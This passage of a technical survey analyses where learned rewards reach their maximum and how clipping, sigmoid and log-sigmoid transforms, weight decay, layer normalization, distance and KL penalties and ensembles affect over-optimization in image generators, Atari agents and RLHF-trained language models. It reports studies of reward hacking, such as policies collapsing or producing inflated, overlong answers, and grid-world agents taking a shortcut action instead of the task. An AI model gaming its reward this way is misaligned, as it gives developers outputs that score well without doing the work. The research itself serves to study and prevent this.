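The images often deteriorate if tuning continues. When Clark and colleagues tuned a generator on a reward that predicts aesthetic ratings, its pictures of animals improved at first, but it then collapsed to very similar high-scoring images. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) also reports a loss of diversity. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns, and *PAST* (2026) describes distorted shapes, lost detail and uniform patterns.

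To test several remedies, Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and used a different learned reward to check whether the images had really improved. Scaling down the weight changes after training worked better than stopping early or penalizing distance from the original generator. Randomly switching off 95 per cent of the units in the aesthetic reward didn't prevent the collapse. A bonus for differences between images increased diversity but lowered the aesthetic scores and could make the images too stylized.

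*Explore or Converge?* attributes the problem to applying the same reward at successive denoising steps, which have different roles in forming the image. *PAST* adds rewards for exploration during the intermediate steps and reports that this reduces the problem.

The generator may collapse to a single image even if the reward has no errors. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that this collapse follows from maximizing the expected reward. The expected reward can't exceed the highest reward, and it equals the highest reward only if the generator always produces an image with that reward. If one image scores even slightly higher than all the others, the optimal generator makes only that image, wherever it lies in the box.

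### Pixel values at their limits

Clark and colleagues don't report how many colour values reached 0 or 1. The later descriptions of poor images don't show this either, because repeated structures and distorted shapes can occur with every value inside its range. Tuning on HPSv2 made images more colourful, and a mixture of two tuned generators gave more saturated colours. A fully saturated colour has at least one of its three values at 0, so these results are weak evidence that some values moved towards a limit.

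One of their experiments rewarded images for differing from their own rotations, measured by the squared difference between pixel values. This reward is convex, so it has a maximum at a corner of the box, where every colour value is 0 or 1. The tuned generator produced stylized black-and-white images, as expected from a search moving towards such a corner. But the researchers wrote this reward by hand, so the result isn't evidence about what networks learn.

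In another experiment, Clark and colleagues tuned the generator so that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that uses ReLUs, would label pictures of other animals as cats. The pictures gained cat-like textures and mostly kept the shapes of the original animals. The classifier's probability for a class may be highest at some extreme image, but this search was limited to images the generator could make.

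One could test the claim for image rewards by counting the colour values at exactly 0 or 1 in a generator's images before and after tuning, then comparing these counts with those from a direct search over pixels on the same reward. The direct search would indicate which images the reward scores highest, and the comparison would indicate how close the tuned generator can get to them.

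## Clipping and saturating outputs

To prevent runaway scores, engineers often pass a network's output through a saturating function such as sigmoid or tanh, or clip it by replacing every value above a cap with the cap. Either change limits the maximum score, but often the same input still attains it.

### Strictly increasing functions

A function g is strictly increasing if a larger input always gives a larger output. Squashing the learned score r with such a function preserves the ranking of all inputs, because g(r(a)) is higher than g(r(b)) whenever r(a) is higher than r(b), and equal scores stay equal. The set of maximizers therefore also stays the same.

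Between 0 and 10, B reaches its maximum of 3.6 at x = 10. Sigmoid(B) is 0.973 there and 0.881 at x = 2, the edge of the data. The sigmoid shrinks the difference between the two points from 1.6 to 0.09, but x = 10 still scores highest. If x has no upper limit, sigmoid(B) has no maximizer, like a classifier's softmax confidence.

With very small steps, a gradient search on g(r(x)) also follows the same path as a search on r(x), but more and more slowly. The gradient of g(r(x)) is the gradient of r(x) multiplied by the slope of g at the current score, so the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. For sigmoid, the slope is 0.25 at a score of 0, 0.026 at 3.6 and 0.000045 at 10.

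Computer rounding eventually breaks the rule. In 32-bit arithmetic, sigmoid(z) rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 17, which B does at about x = 79. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, this happens at about z = 6.2, or x = 23. Beyond that point the output stays at 1, as it would with a cap.

### Ties above a cap

Clipping never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make unequal scores equal. An input that maximized the original score therefore also maximizes the clipped score, but other inputs may tie with it.

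| Score | x = 2 | x = 7 | x = 10 | Maximizers from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 3 | 3.6 | x = 10 |
| sigmoid(B) | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.973 | x = 10 |
| B with a cap of 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | every x from 7 to 10 |
| B with a cap of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | every x from 2 to 10 |

Where the score is flat, the gradient is zero, so the result depends on the search method and its starting point. With a cap of 3, a search that climbs in small steps from x = 1 stops at about x = 7, while one that starts at x = 9 stays there. With a cap of 2, the search from x = 1 stops at the edge of the data. If the search instead draws random points between 0 and 10 with the same cap and keeps the best, 80 per cent of the points tie for the highest score.

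A cap at the highest score in the data may keep a local search near the data, but it doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the cap is 2, the search starts at a training example with a score of 1, and the score rises with an input that never varied in the data. The search can then reach the cap by changing only that input.

### Uncertain outcomes

Squashing can change the best decision when the outcome is uncertain. For example, the choice might be between a certain x = 2 and a gamble that gives x = 10 with 60 per cent probability and x = 0 otherwise.

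| Score | x = 2 for certain | Average over the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 2.16 |
| sigmoid(B) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| B with a cap of 3 | 2 | 1.8 |

The gamble scores higher than the certain outcome with raw B, but lower with the other two scores. Sigmoid shrinks the gain from x = 2 to x = 10 much more than it shrinks the loss from x = 2 to x = 0. The gamble is therefore worth taking with sigmoid(B) only if the probability of x = 10 is above 80 per cent, compared with 56 per cent with raw B.

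This threshold is the score difference between x = 2 and x = 0 divided by that between x = 10 and x = 0. A transformation preserves every such choice only if it preserves all these ratios, and only multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant does that.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that many reward functions usually fit the same data, and that this ambiguity is harmless if all of them lead to the same result in the intended application. For example, a strictly increasing transformation of the reward doesn't change which single input is best, but it can change which of two gambles has the higher expected reward.

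Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so squashing the reward can change which policy is best, just as it can change which gamble is best. It wouldn't change the best choice for a policy with full control over the outcome and nothing else to consider, because that policy could produce the highest-scoring outcome every time. But a robot's foot may slip, and a language model uses the same weights for many prompts. Suppose a change in the weights raises the score on one prompt from 3 to 5 and lowers it on another from 0 to −1. The average raw score rises by 0.5, but the average after a sigmoid falls by about 0.1.

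### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Squashing causes a similar problem when rewards arrive over many steps, because the sum of the squashed rewards differs from the squashed sum. A single reward of 3 is larger than two rewards of 1 combined, but after tanh the single reward becomes 0.995 and the two smaller ones add up to 1.52. Sigmoid also turns a reward of 0 into 0.5, which rewards the agent for prolonging the episode.

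*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) accepted this kind of distortion when training agents on seven Atari games whose scores differed greatly in scale. To use one learning rate for all the games, it set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. It warned that the agent could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every nonzero reward is larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it receives rewards rather than their total.

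Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, illustrate the loss with a simplified bowling game of one throw. After clipping, any policy that hits at least one pin is optimal. They leave the rewards alone and compress the Q-values instead, with

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

This function is strictly increasing and has no upper limit. The paper proves that training with it preserves the optimal policy when each action always has the same result, and notes that the key step of the proof fails when results are random. For example, an even chance of a final reward of 100 or 0 averages 50, which is better than a guaranteed 40. But h(40) is 5.8, while the average of h(100) and h(0) is 5.0, so an agent trained with h takes the 40.

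The benefit of clipping in these games came largely from putting the rewards on a common scale. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on 57 games, with and without PopArt, a method that continually rescales the training targets. Without PopArt, the agent's median score barely reached 60 per cent of human performance with clipped rewards and was close to zero with unclipped ones. With PopArt, the median was 110 per cent with clipped rewards and 101 per cent with unclipped ones. An earlier paper on the method, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), describes how unclipped rewards changed agents' behaviour. In Time Pilot, the agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level.

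According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Pohlen and colleagues' method of compressing values later became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards.

### Training with a bounded output

The proof about maximizers assumes the network is already trained. If the saturating function is part of the network during training, the weights adapt to it and the maximizer can move.

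Suppose a reward model computes f(x) = wx + b. Eight annotators prefer x = 1 to x = 0, and one prefers x = 0 to x = 10. If the score is f itself, the comparison loss is lowest when w is about −0.04. A steeply rising line would fit the eight annotators, but it would rank the ninth annotator's pair in the wrong order, with a score gap ten times as large. Because w is negative, the maximum between 0 and 10 is at x = 0, and applying tanh to f after training would leave it there.

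If the score during training is tanh(f), the gap between two scores cannot exceed 2, so the ninth annotator's pair can add only a limited amount to the loss. The rising line f(x) = 6x − 3 has a total loss of 3.1, while every falling line has a loss above 5.5, so the best fit now has its maximum at x = 10. Training might not find this fit, because gradient descent from w = b = 0 first moves towards a falling line, with or without the tanh.

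*PEBBLE* (2021) trains simulated robots on comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Its reward model is an ensemble of three networks with leaky ReLUs and a final tanh that bounds the output. The paper uses the tanh to make reward learning more stable. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) only rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05, since its scale was arbitrary.

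PEBBLE adds up the rewards in each clip before comparing two clips. On the walking and running tasks, each clip had 50 steps, so the gap between their totals could approach 100, and tanh hardly limited how confident the model could be. If annotators had compared single steps, the gap would have stayed below 2 and the predicted preference below 88 per cent.

With 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three such tasks. Its ablations varied the pre-training, the relabelling of old experience, the choice of comparisons and the length of the behaviour clips, but not the tanh, so the bound may have contributed little to this result.

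### Log-sigmoid rewards for language models

In RLHF, training usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, u(y) its score and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(u(y)/β)

The size of a score difference therefore matters even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose x = 2 and x = 10 are the only possible answers, the original model chooses them equally often, and β = 1. Training on B raises the probability of x = 10 to 83 per cent, while training on sigmoid(B) raises it only to 52 per cent. With a smaller β, training on sigmoid(B) could also reach 83 per cent, so a fair test compares policies that have moved equally far from the original model.

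Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use this formula to choose a transformation. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer for the same prompt, and derive the score

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of the reference answer. Far below the reference, this score is almost a straight line. Above the reference, it flattens towards an upper limit of zero.

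In Wang and colleagues' example, people would prefer one answer to the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01. The researchers doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

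They tested the method on about 86,000 human comparisons of answers, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used half the data to train small reward models and took prompts from the other half to train a version of PaLM 2. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of rewards for the original model's answers to each prompt. For harmlessness, it was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

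The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every distance from the original model. This held when win rates were judged by a prompted PaLM 2 model and by a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which might share some of the smaller model's errors. At similar distances, the transformed reward also produced fewer very high and very low scores, and fewer answers that relied on lists or on advice to consult a professional.

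Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the formula predicts, because adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made the results worse. Comparison data determine each prompt's scores only up to an added constant, so a fixed threshold of zero may be far too high for one prompt and far too low for another.

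With a single reward, the transformation can't change the result of best-of-n sampling, because it preserves the ranking of answers to a prompt, but it can change the result when several rewards are summed. Suppose one answer beats its references with a probability of 90 per cent on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another with probabilities of 45 and 99 per cent. Their summed raw rewards, measured from the references, are equal. Summing the log-sigmoids is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so it favours the first answer, by 0.81 to 0.45. In tests with up to 191 samples per prompt, selecting by the transformed sum produced more answers that improved on the typical original answer in both respects.

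### Sigmoid rewards and later tests

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use

sigmoid(r − r_ref)

averaged over one or more reference answers from the original model. They call this Preference as Reward (PAR), because it equals the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer the new answer. Unlike the log-sigmoid, it is bounded on both sides, and it is steepest near the reference, where training starts.

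They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, for one pass through about 33,000 examples with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model, then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives results on two benchmarks, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the score out of 10 on MT-Bench.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | Average length | MT-Bench |
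|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardized by running mean and deviation | 0.0 | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6 | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Clipping failed here with a cap that rose as training raised the average score, so the failure doesn't necessarily count against fixed caps. In a separate test with a fixed cap of 5, the reward model's scores stayed lower and the win rate was higher than with the raw reward. A stronger KL penalty had a similar effect.

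The log-sigmoid result only partly supports Wang and colleagues. Training with the log-sigmoid worked far better than training with the raw reward, but the resulting win rate was slightly below the original model's. Fu and colleagues also compared single checkpoints after a fixed amount of training, whereas Wang and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from the original model. Finally, the raw reward failed so badly in Fu and colleagues' setup that beating it is weak evidence.

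PAR leaves the highest-scoring answer to each prompt unchanged, because the average of several sigmoids of r is still strictly increasing in r. Its advantage must therefore come from how training approaches that answer. Fu and colleagues attribute much of it to the critic, a value function that PPO trains alongside the policy and that learns poorly from very large rewards. They prove that with rewards between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)². At their setting of γ = 0.999, this bound is one million, which is too loose to explain much. Ignoring the KL penalty, the variance is at most 0.25, because PAR gives only one reward per answer, between 0 and 1.

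Further tests used four base models and a different dataset. PPO training on the raw reward eventually lowered the win rate for three of the four models, to zero for Gemma2-9B, while training with PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward. Two of the researchers also compared 200 answers from PAR training with the original model's and preferred the PAR answers about 70 per cent of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5 per cent.

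PAR helped less with GRPO, an algorithm without a critic. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell to about 0.52 with the raw reward and 0.62 with PAR. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the win rate was slightly higher with the raw reward (0.84) than with PAR (0.81).

GRPO's scaling may be another reason. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. If three answers score 5, 6 and 7 above the reference, this scaling turns the raw rewards into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Applying a sigmoid before the scaling gives −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00, so the scaling restores most of the differences that the sigmoid removed.

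Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint. It mainly lets training run longer before the answers get worse.

Clipping may matter even less when training has other safeguards. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the limits on a learned reward while training Llama3.2-3B on school maths problems. The model solved 57 per cent of problems at the first attempt with limits of −1 and 1, 52 per cent with −10 and 10, and 58 per cent with no limits, showing no clear trend. All these runs included a KL penalty and frequent reward-model updates, and the paper calls clipping a secondary design choice under those conditions.

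### A bounded reward that still misled the learner

A low limit on a reward also doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, rewarded agents in small grid worlds for completing a task, such as finding a key and opening a door, and for relieving three artificial needs. The needs started at 0.5 each, and the needs reward at each step was the fall in the sum of their squares. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting sum minus the final sum, so their total could not exceed 0.75. The task reward for solving the door task by the shortest route was at least 0.96.

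Metoyer then added an action that set all the needs to zero. With it, agents solved the door task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet on each of 200 sampled layouts, the behaviour with the highest total reward solved the task, so the learner had failed to find the reward's maximum. When each use of the action reduced the reward by 0.1, agents solved the task in every run.

The experiment is evidence that an upper limit alone doesn't make a reward safe. It doesn't test where learned rewards reach their maximum, because Metoyer wrote these rewards by hand.

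### Good answers above the cap

Once an answer's score reaches a cap, training can no longer improve the answer. If an excellent answer would score 6 and a good one 4, a cap of 3 makes their scores equal. A sigmoid keeps them in order but leaves a difference of only 0.016.

Such small differences slow training down. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward among the model's initial answers, averaged over prompts. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can therefore still train a language model extremely slowly. If half the answers score 5 above the reference and half score 7, the raw variance is 1. A sigmoid reduces it to about 0.000008, which makes the minimum time about 50 times as long, other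 things being equal. Multiplying the sigmoid's outputs by a large constant can restore the variance, but it can't separate answers that a cap has made equal.

Slower training is part of the protection, because it holds back overrated answers as well as good ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how reliable the high scores are. Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's predicted preferences tracked the judge's win rates up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 above the reference, and became less reliable beyond that. A limit near that score would mostly discard differences that the model couldn't measure well.

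A better reward model would lose more from a low cap. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among high-scoring answers is the critical factor in how well a language model performs after training. It scored answers against written criteria and checked whether the scores picked the same answer as a stronger judge. Among high-scoring pairs, agreement ranged from 40.3 to 49.2 per cent, depending on how the researchers wrote the criteria. Agreement was highest when they refined the criteria by comparing pairs of excellent answers, which a low cap would have treated as equal.

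*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) deliberately creates ties across the whole range of scores. It groups answers with nearly equal rewards, using a tolerance of 10 per cent of the spread within a batch, so large differences between high scores are preserved. On a benchmark where some prompts have several equally acceptable answers, the grouping widened the margin between acceptable and unacceptable answers for three of four reward models. According to the paper, the right tolerance depends on how training uses the rewards.

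## Regularization of the network and of the search

Clipping and squashing change a score after the network has computed it. Engineers can also regularize the network itself, through its weights or layers, or penalize the search when it moves away from the training data.

### Smaller weights

Multiplying a network's output by a positive constant below 1 makes every slope shallower but leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. For example, halving B's output lowers its maximum between 0 and 10 to 1.8, but the maximum is still at x = 10.

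Shrinking the input weights can move the maximizer farther from the origin. Halving every first-layer weight while leaving the biases unchanged turns f(x) into f(x/2), so A's peak moves from x = 2 to x = 4.

Weight decay acts during training, so it can also change which function the network learns. The new function's maximizer need not be nearer the data. For example, suppose an affine model has two inputs, u and v, each with variance 1 in the data and a correlation of 0.9, and the true score is 3u − v. Without weight decay, training recovers this function, and its maximizer with both inputs between 0 and 10 is (10, 0). Adding 0.3 times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error gives slopes of about 1.36 for u and 0.36 for v. Both are smaller in size, but the slope for v has changed sign, so the maximizer moves to (10, 10), where the true score is 20 instead of 30.

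In other cases weight decay does not determine whether the network keeps rising or levels off. For data on a line between 0 and 2, both kinds of network can have equally small weights, as seen with the smallest-weight functions.

### Layer normalization in a finite network

Layer normalization subtracts the mean from the n values in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. As with text rewards, the list of results then has length √n whatever the input was, and applying relu can't make it longer. If a linear output layer with weights a and offset b₀ comes next, then

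|f(x) − b₀| ≤ |a|√n

Each additional layer in between multiplies the length by at most a fixed factor and adds at most a fixed amount, so the bound is larger but still finite.

A network with layer normalization isn't piecewise linear, so premise 1 no longer applies to it. Suppose the normalization directly follows the first linear layer, which has weights W. Along the ray x + td, the values that enter the normalization are z + tv, where z is their starting list and v = Wd. Write z̃ and ṽ for z and v with their means subtracted, and sd for the standard deviation of a list. The normalized values are

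(z̃ + tṽ) / sd(z̃ + tṽ)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by t shows that the normalized values approach ṽ / sd(ṽ) as t grows. The rest of the network is continuous, so the output approaches a constant that depends on the direction d but not on the starting point. The argument fails only if ṽ is zero, meaning that every unit changes at the same rate. Subtracting the mean then cancels the change, and the output stays the same along the whole ray. Normalization after several ReLU layers gives the same result, because its inputs eventually change linearly with t.

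The output can approach its constant from below or from above, and this affects where the maximizer lies. Suppose three hidden units receive the values x, −1 and 1. After normalization and relu, the first and third units output

relu(√2 x / √(x² + 3)) and relu((3 − x) / √(2(x² + 3)))

If a network outputs the first of these, its output rises for all positive x towards a limit of √2 that it never reaches. Like sigmoid(B), it has no maximizer, but on the interval from 0 to 10 its maximum is at x = 10. If a network outputs the second, its output peaks at x = −1 with a value of exactly √2 and is lower everywhere else. The first case shows that a bounded output can still peak at the edge of the input set, as the robot controllers' actions did even with layer normalization.

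The bound also depends on the trained weights, which the data may not restrict. In this example, the second unit is active only when x is below −3. If all the training inputs lie between 0 and 2, its output weight could be 1,000,000 without changing the training loss, and the output would approach about 707,000 as x decreases. Ziomek and colleagues state more generally in Proposition 3.4 that, for some networks with layer normalization, the training loss can be minimized by weights that give arbitrarily large outputs. A limit that holds for every trained network therefore has to rely on how training selects the weights. Plain gradient descent wouldn't produce the weight of 1,000,000 from an ordinary random start, because the gradient for that weight is always zero.

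### Layer normalization in very wide networks

In the kernel regime, the average prediction is a weighted sum of the kernel values k(x, xⱼ). Without normalization, a single training example can make this sum unbounded. If the target at x₁ is y, the average prediction at tx₁ is

y k(tx₁, x₁) / k(x₁, x₁)

and k(tx₁, x₁) grows without limit as t increases. Theorem 3.1 of Ziomek and colleagues uses this growth to construct training sets with several inputs, all pointing within 90 degrees of one another, for which the contributions can't cancel in every direction.

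With at least one layer normalization anywhere in the network, they prove that k(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. A limit on the predictions follows. The kernel is a dot product of feature vectors, k(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′), so the average prediction is ψ(x)·q for a fixed vector q. The length of ψ(x) is at most √C. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the N training inputs, λ its smallest eigenvalue, and Y the size of the largest target. The squared length of q is yᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the list of targets, and this is at most NY²/λ. Multiplying the two lengths gives

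|average prediction| ≤ Y√(CN/λ)

This is Theorem 3.3, but the formula printed in the paper grows only with the square root of Y. That can't be right, because doubling every target doubles the prediction. Suppose there is one training example with a target of 100, and k(x, x) equals C everywhere. The trained network outputs 100 at the training input, but the printed formula limits the prediction to 10. The formula derived here gives a limit of 100.

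The limit can be very loose. With 100 examples, C = 1 and λ = 0.01, it is 100 times the largest target, and two nearly identical training inputs can make λ much smaller than 0.01. The limit applies to the average prediction over random initializations, not to each network. The theorem extends to GELU and Swish, and to almost any architecture that begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalization. With such an architecture, the kernel depends on the inputs only through a similarity close to the cosine of the angle between them. This similarity approaches a constant as one input moves out along a ray, so the average prediction does too, as in the finite network.

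Ziomek and colleagues tested the theory on the sine wave, straight line and quadratic described earlier. The outputs of networks with layer normalization levelled off soon after the data ended, and the position of the normalization made little difference. Levelling off is wrong for the straight line, and Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded extrapolation isn't always correct.

They also tested two practical problems. In the first, networks learned to predict how far a protein's atoms deviate from a reference structure, using nine measurements of the protein. The training proteins all had surface areas below 20,000 square ångströms. On proteins with larger areas, networks with layer normalization explained 50 per cent of the variation, against 31 per cent for plain networks, though all the networks explained between 58 and 60 per cent on small proteins.

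The bound on the output can't be the whole explanation. The paper also tested XGBoost, whose predictions are also bounded because it adds up decision trees, and XGBoost explained only 27 per cent.

In the second problem, networks estimated people's ages from photographs. They were trained on faces from four ethnic groups and tested on faces from outside those groups. Networks with layer normalization again outperformed those without it. Neither test involved a search for high outputs, so the evidence covers typical unfamiliar inputs, not the input that maximizes the output.

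### Penalties on distance

A penalty on the search can move the maximizer without any change to the network. The simplest penalty grows with the square of the distance from a familiar input. For B and a familiar input of x = 1, the search maximizes

B(x) − (k/2)(x − 1)²

Past x = 2, B rises by 0.2 per unit and the penalty's slope is k(x − 1), so the two slopes are equal at x = 1 + 0.2/k.

| k | Maximizer, with no limits on x |
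|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 |

B's slope drops from 1 to 0.2 at 2, so the maximizer stays there over a wide range of k. Any ReLU network has a maximizer under a quadratic penalty, because its output grows at most linearly with distance. If the output never changes by more than L per unit of distance, every maximizer lies within L/k of the familiar input.

The output of a network with gated units can outgrow this penalty. For the gated unit with both weights equal to 1, k must be above 2 to keep the search bounded. With two gated layers, the output grows as a fourth power and eventually exceeds any quadratic penalty.

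A penalty proportional to distance works only if it is steeper than the score. Subtracting 0.1|x − 1| from B leaves a slope of 0.1 to the right, so the search still moves outward forever. Subtracting 0.3|x − 1| puts the maximizer at x = 2. With several inputs, the penalty has to exceed the asymptotic slope in every direction. For D, the steepest slope per unit of distance is about 0.71, in the direction (1, −1). Finding this direction can be hard in a large network, but with one hidden layer, the sum of each positive output weight times the length of that unit's input weight vector is an upper bound on every asymptotic slope. The bound is 2 for D, so a penalty steeper than 2 is safe.

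When the search has a penalty, the scale of the score matters. Halving B moves the maximizer exactly as far as doubling k does, so smaller output weights can bring the search closer to the data. Without a penalty, smaller output weights have no effect on the search.

Penalties also allow some movement in directions where the data contain no information. Suppose an input u never varied during training and the network learned an arbitrary slope of 1.2 with respect to u. With k = 0.2, the search moves u by 6 units if the slope stays constant over that distance. The convex-hull constraint would keep u at its training value.

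### Gaussian and exponential starting policies

RLHF usually penalizes KL divergence instead of distance. With penalty weight β, the best policy is again proportional to the original policy times exp(r/β). To see how this relates to a linear reward, suppose the policy chooses a single number x instead of a text.

Suppose the original policy is Gaussian with mean m and variance s², and the reward is gx. The new probability of x is proportional to

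exp(−(x − m)²/(2s²) + gx/β)

Completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of

m + gs²/β

With m = 1, s = 1, g = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the mean moves from 1 to 3. Reducing β to 0.01 moves it to 21. The new mean equals the maximizer under a quadratic penalty with k = β/s², so a KL penalty restricts movement most in directions where the original policy varies least, and an input that the original policy never varies doesn't move at all.

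The result changes if the original policy has fatter tails. Suppose x is positive and its probability density is proportional to exp(−x/ℓ), which has mean ℓ. The new density is proportional to

exp(−(1/ℓ − g/β)x)

This is a valid distribution only if β is larger than gℓ, and its mean is then βℓ/(β − gℓ). For ℓ = 1 and g = 0.2, the mean is 2 at β = 0.4, 5 at β = 0.25 and 21 at β = 0.21. At β = 0.2 or below, no policy maximizes the penalized reward. The KL penalty now behaves like a penalty proportional to distance, which fails when the reward rises faster than the penalty.

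A limit on the KL divergence is safer than a weak penalty in this case. If the policy's divergence from the original is at most 1 nat (the unit when using natural logarithms), the average of x can't exceed about 3.1, however steep the reward is.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study KL penalties when the learned reward is the true utility V plus an error X. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, so the exponential distribution is light-tailed.

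Their first theorem is that if rewards under the original policy are heavy-tailed, the average reward can become as large as one likes at almost no cost in KL divergence. The proof raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) log(1 / P(X > t))

and for a heavy-tailed distribution this tends to zero as t grows. For example, suppose that the probability of exceeding t is t⁻³. With c = 10 and t equal to one million, the new policy gets a reward above one million only once in 100,000 tries. Its average reward rises by about 15 and its divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t) instead, the same change raises the average by about 10 and costs about 10 nats.

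If the error is heavy-tailed but the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy can get an enormous reward while its average utility stays close to that of the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their third theorem applies the construction to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. Bounding each individual reward helps because a bounded reward has no heavy tail, but applying a sigmoid to the average reward doesn't, since a tiny change in the policy can bring that average close to its highest value.

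A ReLU network's output grows at most linearly with its input, so Gaussian inputs always give light-tailed rewards. But if an input is heavy-tailed, as financial returns often are, and the reward keeps rising linearly with it, however gently, a KL penalty fails at every β.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average utility of the best policy grows without limit as β falls. Because exp((X + V)/β) splits into a factor for X and a factor for V, the policy raises V as much as it would if there were no error. The theorem assumes that a best policy exists at every β, but the exponential example shows that this fails for some distributions that count as light-tailed.

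It matters a great deal that the error is independent of the utility V. In a counterexample from the paper, V has a standard normal distribution. The error is zero when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is inside it. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but nearly every answer with a very high reward has a V between −1 and 1, because the error can raise the rewards of only those answers. The paper gives the limiting average utility as 0. It should be 1, because answers with V near 1 reach a given high reward with the smallest error, but either way the average utility doesn't grow with the reward.

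To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens had a longer tail, which could be light or heavy. The researchers then searched directly for high-scoring token strings. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the original model. A policy that used this string 1 per cent of the time would move 13 nats from the original model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

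This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in that model, but the search was fairly weak, and a finite set of texts can't have an infinite tail. Since the rewards looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline Gao and colleagues measured came from a dependence between error and utility. Policies that search for high errors may find text with features that people dislike.

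### Pessimistic scores from several networks

Instead of penalizing distance, one can penalize uncertainty. A common method is to lower the score where the members of an ensemble disagree. In an ensemble of ReLU networks, each output finally becomes a straight line sᵢt + cᵢ along a ray. The mean of the outputs then grows at the average of the slopes sᵢ, and their standard deviation grows at the standard deviation of those slopes. The mean minus c times the standard deviation therefore falls far along the ray only if

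c × (standard deviation of the slopes) > average slope

Suppose five networks agree at the edge of the data and have slopes of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 beyond it. The standard deviation of the slopes is about 0.07, so c must be above 2.8.

| Score | Behaviour along the ray |
|---|---|
| Mean | rises by 0.20 per unit |
| Lowest of the five | rises by 0.10 per unit |
| Mean − standard deviation | rises by 0.13 per unit |
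| Mean − 3 × standard deviation | falls by 0.01 per unit |
| Mean − variance | rises to a peak at t = 20, then falls |

Subtracting the variance eventually makes the penalized reward fall, unless all the slopes are equal, because the variance grows with the square of the distance. But the peak can be far away. If the five slopes had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.07, the peak would be at t = 1,000.

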